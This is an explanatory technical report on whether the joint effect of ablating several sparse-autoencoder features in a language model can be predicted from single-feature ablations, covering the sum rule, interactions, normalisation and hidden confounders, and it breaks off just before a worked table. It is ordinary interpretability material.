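# Predicting the joint effect of ablating several features in a language model from single-feature ablations when causes are hidden

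## What is being predicted, and from which experiments?

In an ablation experiment, a researcher switches off part of a neural network, runs the network again and records how the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, rely on ablation because it gives causal evidence rather than just correlations. Most ablations change one part at a time, but people often use them to draw conclusions about several parts together, such as that a set of parts produces a behaviour or that removing the whole set would eliminate it. Whether the single ablations support a conclusion about the joint one is a problem in causal inference, and the answer depends heavily on causes that the analysis leaves out.

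Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked on a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses but trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They estimated the effect of each internal feature separately, had a person judge which of the influential features were unrelated to profession, and then ablated those features together. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, near chance. They used the single-feature estimates to find candidates for removal, but had to run the joint ablation to learn whether removing them together worked.

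### Inside a forward pass

A language model takes a text, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. One complete run from prompt to scores is a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and at each token position a transformer carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A typical layer has an attention block followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

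stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention block consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and each move information from one position to another. Their outputs are added together. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports heads that raise the score of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The head studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, also helps to complete acronyms. Heads and single neurons often have several functions like this, which makes them awkward units for causal questions. Ablating that head removes both functions, so the measured effect is a single number that combines them.

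A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers finer units. It is a second, much smaller network that takes the activation vector h at one place in the model and rewrites it as

h = b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + e

where each d is a fixed direction, each z measures how active that direction is on the current token, b is a constant and e is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most of the z's are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some authors reserve the word "feature" for a human concept and call the SAE's own unit a "latent". The thing a researcher can set is the latent, and most papers call it a feature anyway.

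### Switching a feature off, or turning it up

The error term e can be large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which GPT-4, with its activations replaced by the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. So a researcher who replaces h with a reconstruction that lacks one feature also removes e, and changes far more than that one feature.

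The remedy is to put the error back. As *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains, the SAE then leaves the model's output unchanged until someone edits a feature. Setting feature j to a value r alters a single term, and everything else cancels:

new h = h + (r − zj)·dj

If feature j has activity 4 and the researcher wants it at zero, the edit subtracts only 4·dj. Edits to several features in the same layer add together. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablate features by making these edits at every token position except the first. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) make them at one chosen position.

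*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) uses another defensible convention, which drops the SAE's reconstruction error from both runs and compares the reconstruction with and without the feature. The edit is the same vector as when the error is kept, but it is applied to a different activation, so the measured effect can differ because later layers are nonlinear. Comparing an ablated reconstruction with the original activation is a mistake, because the difference then mixes the feature's removal with the SAE's reconstruction error.

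The choice of r is less settled. Zero ablation uses r = 0. Mean ablation uses the feature's average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation copies the value from another prompt, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) draws independently each time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and may not be neutral. This objection is strongest for attention heads, whose output usually has a non-zero average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both that average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero is easier to defend for an SAE feature, which is already zero on most tokens. When several features are resampled together, copying all their values from one prompt is a different joint intervention from copying each value from a different prompt.

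Steering, in contrast to ablation, sets a feature to a chosen value, often far above its normal range, or adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum observed activity, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In another test, they asked the model for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Clamping a feature associated with addition at five times its maximum changed the model's answer from 2 to 3.

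### The network as a causal model

Causal inference typically describes edits like these using a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations, one per variable, that each give the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for a variable X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Saengkyongam and Silva (2020) use this framework in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* for a problem very close to the one in this report. An SCM can represent a neural network (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2021), and the same framework covers ablation and steering (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). It fits unusually well here because the equations are the network's own computations and the researcher can overwrite any of them.

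For K chosen features with values A1, …, AK and an output Y, the picture is this:

```
prompt ────> features A1, ..., AK ────> output Y
   │                                       ▲
   └───────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The upper path runs through the chosen features. The lower arrow represents every other route from prompt to output, through other features, attention heads, and the SAE's error term. Features in an earlier layer can influence features in a later one, but features from a single SAE at one layer are all computed from the same activations and do not influence each other there.

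A forward pass is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same activations and scores. Researchers usually take Y to be a score, not a sampled word. Marks and colleagues, for instance, use the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Y therefore varies only because prompts are drawn at random from some collection, and its distribution and expected value can differ between collections for the same network.

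In SCM terms, the prompt acts as the noise and enters every equation at once. This makes it a hidden confounder, a common cause of a feature and the output, or of several features, that the analysis leaves out. The researcher knows the prompt, but an analysis that keeps only K feature values and one output discards it, along with everything else the network computed from it. The SAE's error is also discarded. Sharkey and colleagues report that much of this error's size and direction is predictable from the activation itself, so it does not behave like harmless random error.

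Because of confounding, observing a feature at some value differs from setting it to that value. Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Google's Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks features by how their activity varies with the answer across prompts ranked one feature first, but zero-ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their aggregate results agree with it. Across single-feature ablations with a non-zero effect, predictions from a linear fit to the observed activity got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

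### Three kinds of data and one target

A researcher can collect three kinds of runs:

- Untouched runs, which give the joint distribution of A1, …, AK and Y over prompts.
- Single-intervention runs, with one feature set to a value and everything downstream recomputed. There is one such family per feature, written do(a1), do(a2) and so on.
- Joint runs, with several features set in the same forward pass.

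The target is

E[Y | do(a1, …, aK)]

This quantity is the average of Y over prompts when all K features are forced to the stated values. Subtracting E[Y], the average with no features forced, gives the joint effect. Saengkyongam and Silva ask when the first two kinds of data determine the quantity without any of the third. If they do, the quantity is identifiable, meaning that every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and reproduces the available distributions gives the same answer.

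A quantity can be non-identifiable even when the network is completely known, because identifiability concerns what follows from a given set of measurements. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of response functions, runs without interventions do not in general identify even the first-order effect of a single intervention. Two functions can agree on every activation that natural prompts produce and disagree just outside that region, where the ablation or steering lands. Someone who holds the weights can measure the effect by running the edited network, but identifiability still matters to a researcher who has only single-feature effects.

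Single and joint ablations also differ in which features can still change. Under do(a1), the model recomputes any later feature among the K, so part of feature 1's effect may pass through feature 2. Under do(a1, a2), the researcher holds feature 2 fixed, which blocks that path. Adding the two single effects can therefore count the same influence twice.

### One prompt, all prompts, or the prompts where the feature fires

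"The effect of ablating feature 7" can refer to three different numbers.

The narrowest quantity to predict is the effect on one prompt, which is the output with the edit minus the output without it. We can measure this effect directly by running the model on the same prompt twice, whereas nobody can observe a drug's effect on a single patient, who either took it or did not. The effects vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. When Hoang and colleagues removed individual features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts, they found few features whose effects on the output scores all pointed along one direction.

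The quantity in the target formula is an average over all prompts. For a sparse feature, it can be tiny just because the feature rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in a hundred, and zero-ablating it there lowers Y by 2. On the other ninety-nine prompts the ablation has no effect, so the overall average is −0.02.

Averaging only over prompts where the feature is active recovers the −2. Hoang and colleagues use only such prompts and require at least eight per feature, which cut one of their feature sets from 12,900 to 7,715. When several features are ablated together, the natural group is the prompts on which all of them fire in the run without ablation. That group may be small, and it is a different population from the full set of prompts, so an effect measured on one does not carry over to the other. The distinction between active and inactive prompts is less sharp for mean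 ablation and steering, because they also change activations on prompts where a feature is inactive.

When a feature fires rarely, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient of the output can also badly misestimate the average effect of ablation. Suppose a feature fires with activity 5 on one prompt in ten, and the output's gradient along the feature's direction is 0.4 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Zero ablation changes the output by −5 × 0.4 = −2 on those prompts, so the true average effect is −0.2. The average edit is −0.5 and the average gradient is 0.04, so their product is −0.02, a tenth of the true effect. Guo and colleagues isolate this discrepancy as a separate term, the covariance between edit and gradient, and name the ablation of rarely firing features as a typical source of it.

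### Interactions

The simplest prediction of a joint effect is the sum of the single effects, called the sum rule. For two features, the interaction is the joint effect minus this sum. What a positive or negative interaction means depends on whether the single effects are positive or negative.

Three features have three pairwise interactions and possibly a three-way interaction that the pairwise ones don't account for. Suppose the output on one prompt is 6.0 when nothing is ablated, and the seven possible ablations give the invented values below.

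| Features ablated | Output | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −1.0 | – |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1.5 | – |
| 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.0 | −4.0 | +0.5 |

Features 1 and 2 partly compensate for each other. Ablating either one alone has a small effect, but ablating both has a large one, which is why their interaction is negative (−2.0). Features 2 and 3 show the reverse pattern. Once feature 2 is ablated, ablating feature 3 as well changes nothing (4.5 either way), as one would expect if feature 3 acted only through feature 2. For all three features, the sum rule predicts −3.0. Adding the three pairwise interactions gives −4.5, and the measured effect is −4.0, so the three-way interaction is +0.5.

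The same bookkeeping works for any number of features. The interaction of a set is its joint effect minus the single effects and interactions of all its smaller subsets. An equivalent recipe, the finite difference that Ma and colleagues use, adds and subtracts the raw outputs with alternating signs. For three features it reads

I(1,2,3) = Y(1,2,3) − Y(1,2) − Y(1,3) − Y(2,3) + Y(1) + Y(2) + Y(3) − Y(none)

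where Y(1,2) is the output with features 1 and 2 ablated. Turned around, it gives the expansion

joint effect = single effects + pairwise interactions + three-way interactions + … + one K-way interaction

This identity holds for every network without further assumptions, so it can't be used on its own to predict joint effects. For K features it has 2^K − 1 terms, as many as there are single and joint effects to measure, and single-feature ablations give only the first K. Predicting joint effects from these requires some reason to think the remaining terms are zero, small or recoverable from other data.

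An interaction also depends on its background, meaning which other features are ablated. In the table, the interaction of features 1 and 2 is −2.0 with feature 3 in place and −1.5 with feature 3 ablated (2.0 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 5.5). The difference is the three-way interaction. Ma and colleagues therefore average each pairwise interaction over random backgrounds. They write their formulas in terms of the features retained instead of those removed, which flips the sign of single-feature and three-way terms but not of pairwise terms.

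The average interaction over prompts equals the interaction computed from the average effects, but averaging can hide failures of the sum rule. If the interaction is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, it averages to zero, and the sum rule appears to hold exactly even though it fails on every prompt. Sparsity can also hide interactions. If two features in the same layer each fire independently on 1% of prompts, they fire together on one prompt in ten thousand. Under zero ablation, the interaction is exactly zero on all other prompts, because at least one feature is already inactive and ablating it changes nothing. Even an interaction of 3 on the prompts where both fire adds only 0.0003 to the overall average. A test of the sum rule on randomly chosen features and prompts would therefore mostly measure whether the features fire together.

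### Why infer when one could measure

There is little reason to infer the joint effect of one known combination of features, because measuring it takes one forward pass per prompt, the same as a single ablation. Saengkyongam and Silva consider a harder case, in which a biologist wants to know what happens when several genes are knocked out together and each combination requires another laboratory experiment.

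Language models have too many combinations of features to test them all. Ma and colleagues study the 16 most active features on each prompt, which have 65,536 subsets, and they ran 384 of these per prompt. Steering each of the 16 features at one of five strengths would give about 150 billion combinations. Even testing only pairs takes far more experiments than testing single features. Ten thousand features need 10,000 single ablations but form about 50 million pairs, each needing runs on many prompts. The 34-million-feature SAE has more than 500 trillion pairs. Sparsity reduces the number on any one token, where 300 active features form 44,850 pairs, but the active set changes from token to token.

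So inference is useful mainly in a search, when a researcher wants the best or worst of many combinations and can run only a few. It is also useful when joint runs are impossible. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so an outside reader of Templeton and colleagues can predict what two of their features would do together only from the published single-feature results.

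## When is the joint effect the sum of the single effects?

The sum rule is exactly right if no ablated feature influences another and each one enters the output through a term of its own:

Y = f1(A1, C) + f2(A2, C) + … + fK(AK, C) + U

Here C is a hidden cause that may affect all the features and the output, and U is any other influence on the output. The functions f1 to fK can have any shape.

### Why the effects add

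Take one prompt, on which the features have natural values a1, …, aK and the hidden cause has value c. Setting feature 1 to r1 doesn't change C, which comes before the feature, and by assumption it doesn't change the other features. Only one term moves:

effect of feature 1 = f1(r1, c) − f1(a1, c)

Setting all K features moves every term in the same way, while C and U stay where they were:

joint effect = [f1(r1, c) − f1(a1, c)] + … + [fK(rK, c) − fK(aK, c)]

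When the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects on every prompt, the average joint effect also equals the sum of the average single effects, provided that all the effects use the same prompts and the same replacement values. Averaging feature 1's effect over the prompts where feature 1 fires, and feature 2's over the prompts where feature 2 fires, gives two numbers whose sum need not equal the average joint effect.

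Confounding alone does not make the joint effect differ from the sum of the single effects. Suppose C is a fair coin, both features copy it, and Y = A1 + 2·A2 − 4·C. Without ablation, the output is −1 when the features are active and 0 when they are inactive. Although the output is lower when the features are active, zero-ablating them lowers it further. When C = 1, the single effects are −1 and −2, and the joint effect is −3. When C = 0, all three effects are zero. The average single effects are therefore −0.5 and −1.0, which sum to the average joint effect of −1.5. Each ablation cuts the link from C to the ablated feature but leaves the −4·C term unchanged, so that term cancels in the difference between the ablated and original outputs.

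The sum rule can also hold however strongly a feature interacts with C. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an extreme case from indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to" with "Anna". They measured the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Copying one attention head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt, with no repeated name, raised this difference by 2.58. Replacing the head's output in the normal run with its output from the altered prompt lowered the difference by only 0.29. The head's effect therefore depends heavily on the state of the rest of the model. This is a problem for the sum rule only if the researcher also ablates the part of the model that the effect depends on.

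### Counting a shared path twice

The sum rule fails if one ablated feature acts through another. Let A1 be a fair coin, let A2 copy A1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise take the opposite value, and let Y = A1 + 2·A2. The average output is 1.5. Zero-ablating A1 leaves A2 at 1 a fifth of the time, so the average falls to 0.4, an effect of −1.1. Zero-ablating A2 lowers the average to 0.5, an effect of −1.0. These effects add up to −2.1, but ablating both features brings the output to 0, a joint effect of −1.5.

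The four kinds of prompt show where the error comes from:

| A1, A2 | Share of prompts | Ablate A1 | Ablate A2 | Sum | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| 1, 0 | 10% | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | | −1.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

In the top row, ablating A1 also switches off A2, so its effect of −3 already includes the −2 from losing A2, and the sum counts that −2 twice. In the next row, the error has the opposite sign. Ablating A1 switches A2 on, which offsets the loss, so the sum leaves out damage that appears when both are ablated. Self-repair works similarly. The interaction, as defined here, is +0.6 on average, even though the equation for Y contains no product of A1 and A2.

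Researchers who study mediation, in which an effect passes through an intermediate variable, split a component's total effect into direct and indirect parts. Gould and colleagues define all three for an attention head. For the total effect, they replace the head's output and recompute everything downstream. For the direct effect, they make the replacement only at the end of the model, so it doesn't affect any later component. For the indirect effect, they pass the replacement to later components but restore the head's own output at the end. With mean ablation, succession accounted for 38% of their successor head's reduction in loss when they measured direct effects, 27% with total effects and 6.5% with indirect effects.

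In this report, a single effect is a total effect. In a linear model without interactions, it equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect, as *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) sets out. In the coin example, A1's total effect of −1.1 is the sum of a direct effect of −0.5 and an indirect effect of −0.6 through A2. Adding A1's direct effect to A2's effect of −1.0 gives the correct joint effect of −1.5.

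Adding direct effects, though, does not always give the joint effect. A direct effect in the sense of Gould and colleagues excludes every route through later components, whereas joint ablation of A1 and A2 blocks only A1's route through A2. If A1 also acts through a third feature that nobody ablates, the prediction should include that part of its effect. The prediction should therefore use each feature's effect along all routes that avoid the other ablated features, which single ablations alone don't measure.

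### Features that combine

The sum rule also fails if two features interact in producing the output, even when neither influences the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes connections inside a model as AND, OR and ADDER gates. The table gives the effects of zero-ablating two features that both start at 1, for each gate and, for comparison, a chain.

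| Output | Ablate 1 | Ablate 2 | Sum | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: A1 + A2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| AND: 1 only if both are 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| OR: 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Chain: A2 copies A1, output is A2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

An OR is the dangerous case for single ablations, because each feature looks irrelevant when ablated alone. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating a redundant group of eleven heads together had an effect of 1.30, while the single effects summed to 0.67.

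One remedy is to start from a corrupted run and restore one component at a time. Restoring either input of an OR brings the output back, so this method detects both. It misses the inputs of an AND, since restoring only one has no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues therefore combine single ablations with single restorations to sort connections into gates.

The AND and the chain have identical rows, so an interaction can't be distinguished from a mediated path using these ablations, even with the joint run included. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied 36 pairs of heads in which one head is thought to pass positional information to the other. In every pair, the joint ablation had a smaller effect than the sum of the single ones, by between 0.004 and 0.503. They interpreted this as serial dependence, and the known circuit supports that interpretation, but an AND would have produced the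 same pattern. Ablating A1 while holding A2 at its natural value can distinguish the two, because the output falls in the AND but stays the same in the chain.

### Same layer, different layers

In a transformer, f1 to fK must account for everything the model computes between the features and the output. It is easier to determine whether one ablated feature can affect the output through another, because that depends on where the features are in the model.

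Features from one SAE at one layer cannot influence each other, even at different token positions, because attention can carry an edit to another position only after that point in the model. The researcher must compute all the edits from the original activation, because SAE directions overlap and encoding the vector again after the first edit could change the other features' values. Ma and colleagues removed features at a single layer and position and still found some departure from additivity in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though it was often small. Later layers must have combined the features nonlinearly, since one chosen feature could not have acted through another.

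Features in different layers can influence each other through any of the computation in between, and the joint effect can depend heavily on how far apart the layers are. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together caused only 15–33% of the degradation expected from summing the single removals, compared with 96–103% for layers spaced apart.

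Even within one layer, components can be in series. In most transformers the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. Suppose a head writes h, and the MLP writes m when the head is there and m′ when it is not. The changes to the stream after the layer are then:

- ablate the head: −h + (m′ − m)
- ablate the MLP: −m
- ablate both: −h − m

The sum of the single effects differs from the joint effect by m′ − m, the change in the MLP's output when the head is ablated. The direct contributions, −h and −m, add up to the joint effect here only because the joint ablation removes the entire MLP output.

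*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) analyses the case where the researcher removes a head and only part of the MLP's output. Removing the head changes the remaining part, and the sum of direct contributions omits exactly this change. To first order, the change is the derivative of the normalisation and MLP together, applied to the head's missing output. If the curvature is bounded, the error of this approximation grows at most with the square of that output's size. For components in two different layers, Khemais derives an exact expression for the extra term, but no usable bound across the layers between them. Some models, including Pythia, feed the attention block and the MLP the same input in parallel, so removing a head does not change the MLP's output in the same layer (m′ = m).

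### Contributions to the logits

There is one place in a transformer where additivity is exact. The model normalises the final residual stream, the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, essentially by dividing it by its overall size ρ. It then scores each token by how far the result points in that token's direction. The scores are called logits. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses this to split a logit into contributions, one per component:

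contribution = activation × (component's output direction · token's direction) / ρ

We omit a fixed rescaling inside the normalisation here. If we freeze ρ and the outputs of all other components, removing any set of components lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions.

A real ablation freezes neither ρ nor the other components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) isolated the role of ρ by subtracting single attention heads at the very end of GPT-2 Small, once with ρ frozen and once with ρ recomputed. On average, the two effects differed by 49% of the recomputed effect's size. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, they did not differ. Oskin performed full ablations on a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture and found that removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors lowered the logit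 by only 42–50% of their summed contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are removed.

Normalisation couples features that do not otherwise interact. Suppose the final stream has 12 units along the output direction, all from feature 1, and 16 units in an unrelated direction, 7 of them from feature 2. Its length is 20, so the normalised output is 12/20 = 0.6. Ablating feature 2 shortens the stream to 15 and raises the output to 0.8, even though feature 2 writes nothing in the output direction. Ablating feature 1 gives 0, and so does ablating both. The single effects are +0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.4, but the joint effect is −0.6.

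Oskin recommends measuring damage by the target's logit minus its strongest competitor's, because a shift common to all logits cancels. But a change in ρ multiplies the logits and therefore their differences, so taking a difference does not restore additivity.

### Curvature and where it comes from

Ma and colleagues prove that the effects of ablating several features at one layer add exactly if the output is an affine function of the edited activation h, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of h's entries. The function has to be affine only over the activations that the edits produce, so a complicated model can satisfy the condition for small edits and fail it for large ones.

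The size of the failure depends on how strongly the output curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it, and the same calculation applies to two edits e1 and e2 of the same activation vector:

interaction = e1ᵀ H e2

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the parallelogram that the two edits span. If H stays roughly constant, halving both edits halves the linear part of each single effect but quarters the interaction. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that removing half of each feature's contribution instead of all of it brought the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings. Steering that clamps features at five or ten times their maximum makes very large edits, so additivity measured under ablation is poor evidence of additivity under steering.

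The curvature comes from ordinary parts of the architecture. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a query computed at one by a key computed at the other. If feature 1 feeds the query and feature 2 feeds the key, the score contains a term proportional to A1·A2, which, like a logical AND, is zero if either factor is zero. A softmax then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, so features that draw attention to different positions compete. These weights multiply the content that the head copies, so a feature that directs attention interacts with a feature that supplies the content.

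MLPs introduce thresholds and products. A neuron that fires only when A1 + A2 exceeds 1 computes an AND of two features that are each 0 or 1. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply one function of the residual stream by another, so a feature that opens the gate interacts with a feature that passes through it.

Hand-built transformers can have little or no interaction between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled into transformer weights by Tracr, a tool that stores each program variable in its own subspace. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tested. A method could therefore predict joint effects accurately on such models and still fail on trained ones.

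The choice of output metric can create an interaction by itself. Suppose two features each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, which is 4 with both in place. The probability of the favoured answer is 0.98. Ablating either feature lowers it to 0.88, and ablating both lowers it to 0.50. The effects on the logit difference add exactly, but the effects on the probability are −0.10, −0.10 and −0.48, which looks like a backup mechanism. Loss has the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a part at right angles to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing these parts separately increased the loss by 0.69 and 1.55, summed over 50 features, while removing the whole contributions increased it by 1.99, less than the 2.23 that adding the separate effects would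 predict. The difference of two log probabilities, which Marks and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it equals the difference of the two logits.

### When hidden causes start to matter

Knowing C has not been necessary so far, but it becomes necessary when a researcher distrusts the sum rule and uses natural variation to fill in the missing joint run. In the coin example, the researcher could select the runs with A1 ablated in which A2 happens to be 0. Their average output is 0, and subtracting the average without ablation, 1.5, gives −1.5, the correct joint effect.

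Now suppose that a hidden cause C, equal to 1 on a fifth of prompts, makes A2 take the opposite value from A1 and also raises the output directly, so that Y = A1 + 2·A2 + 5·C. The single effects are still −1.1 and −1.0, and the joint effect is still −1.5, because the 5·C term cancels from each. But when A1 is ablated, A2 is naturally 0 only on prompts where C = 0. The average output on those prompts is 0, whereas under joint ablation it is 1.0, because C is still 1 on a fifth of prompts. The average output without ablation is now 2.5, so the filled-in estimate of the joint effect is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5.

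*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) writes out this discrepancy for outputs that are sums of separate terms. When the researcher sets a feature to a, its term f(a, C) is averaged over the full distribution of the hidden cause C, but when the feature is only observed at a, the average is over the distribution of C given the observed features. Hidden causes therefore distort a prediction through the features left at their natural values, because the prediction has to use observed values of those features in place of set ones.

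## How can a hidden shared cause leave the joint effect undetermined?

In the last example, a hidden cause biased one estimate of the joint effect. A hidden cause can also make the joint effect impossible to recover from any analysis of untouched runs and interventions on single features. Two networks can behave identically in all of those runs, yet respond differently when a researcher ablates two features together.

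### What counts as hidden in a network

A researcher with the weights can read every number in a forward pass, so a cause is hidden only in the sense that the analysis leaves it out. *Causal Abstraction* calls leaving a variable out marginalisation and illustrates it with a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2. One internal unit, Y1, computes x1 − x2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Y2 does the same for x2 − x1, Y3 computes x1 + x2, and the output is half the sum of all three. If we drop Y3 from the causal model, the equation for the output becomes

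output = ½(Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2)

The network is the same as before, but the inputs now affect the output directly as well as through Y1 and Y2. This makes them a common cause of Y1, Y2 and the output.

Every hidden cause in a language model ultimately comes from the prompt, because the input is the only outside variable in the network's SCM (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, 2026). A useful account of a hidden cause needs to specify which information from the prompt drives the analysed features and by what other routes that information reaches the output.

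The hidden shared cause can be a feature in an earlier layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, a feature in layer 5 can affect two analysed features in layer 10 and also affect the output through unmonitored attention heads.

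The feature carrying the information may also be missing from the SAE's dictionary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which about a third of a larger SAE's features were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. They list a complete dictionary among the assumptions that causal claims need, and found that none of the ten papers they audited had a section devoted to such assumptions.

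A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out missing features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 true features. The fourth design recovered nearly all the true features. In a more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the rest 7–9%. The missed features were mostly the less active ones.

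The SAE's error term contains whatever the dictionary misses. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the error is large in the same contexts across SAEs of different sizes, so it contains systematic omissions. The survey also reports that Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model by removing the error terms for the residual stream, more than by removing those for attention and MLP outputs. The usual ablation procedure adds the error back, so any information that the error shares with the ablated features survives.

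Finally, the model may hold other copies of the information in places the researcher does not edit. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next, and found a single direction that carries most of this influence. Mean-ablating the direction at every position, across a band of layers, left between −3% and 15% of the influence in 19 instruction-tuned models. Ablating it only at the token where the model gave its first answer left 16–88%, because later positions had already received part of the information.

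### Very large activations

Some hidden causes drive dozens of features at once. In many models, early MLPs write extremely large values into a few entries of the residual stream at a few positions. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activations lay along one direction in the ten models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The paper uses "confound" to mean that these values distort two scores used to evaluate SAEs, the variance explained and the damage from ablating a feature, not that they are a common cause in the SCM sense.

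The values do act as a common cause, though. In each model, between 38 and 106 SAE features together reconstruct the main direction, so its size on a token determines how active they all are. It also reaches later layers through all of them, including those the researcher leaves out of the analysis.

These features can make single ablations misleading, because removing both can change the activation less than removing either one. Suppose two features reconstruct an activation of 10 along the main direction. Each contributes 5 along that direction, but one also contributes 12 to the left and the other 12 to the right, so the sideways parts cancel when both are present. Removing one feature shifts the activation by 5 along the main direction and 12 sideways, a total distance of 13. Removing both shifts it by only 10.

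The paper's results for Qwen-2.5-7B are consistent with this. The table gives the increase in loss from ablating the 50 most important features one at a time and all together. It also gives the effects of removing the two parts of each contribution separately.

| Part removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Along the main direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
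| At right angles | 5.07 | 1.98 |

In the first row, the summed damage from the single ablations agrees with the damage from the joint ablation, but for different reasons. The single ablations did nearly all their damage at right angles to the main direction, probably by breaking cancellations, while the joint ablation did most of its damage by removing the main direction itself. There is therefore little reason to expect the same agreement with a different set of features.

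### Two models that agree on every single intervention

To prove that the joint effect is not identifiable, as Kekić and colleagues explain, it is enough to find two causal models that match in all untouched and single-intervention runs but differ in a joint run. Saengkyongam and Silva construct such a pair from variables that are each 0 or 1. A hidden cause U is 1 with probability p. In both models, X1 = U and X2 = X1 AND U. Only the equation for the output differs:

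first model: Y = X1 AND X2 AND U
second model: Y = X2 AND U

The table works through every possible run. An entry of U means that the variable is 1 exactly when U is.

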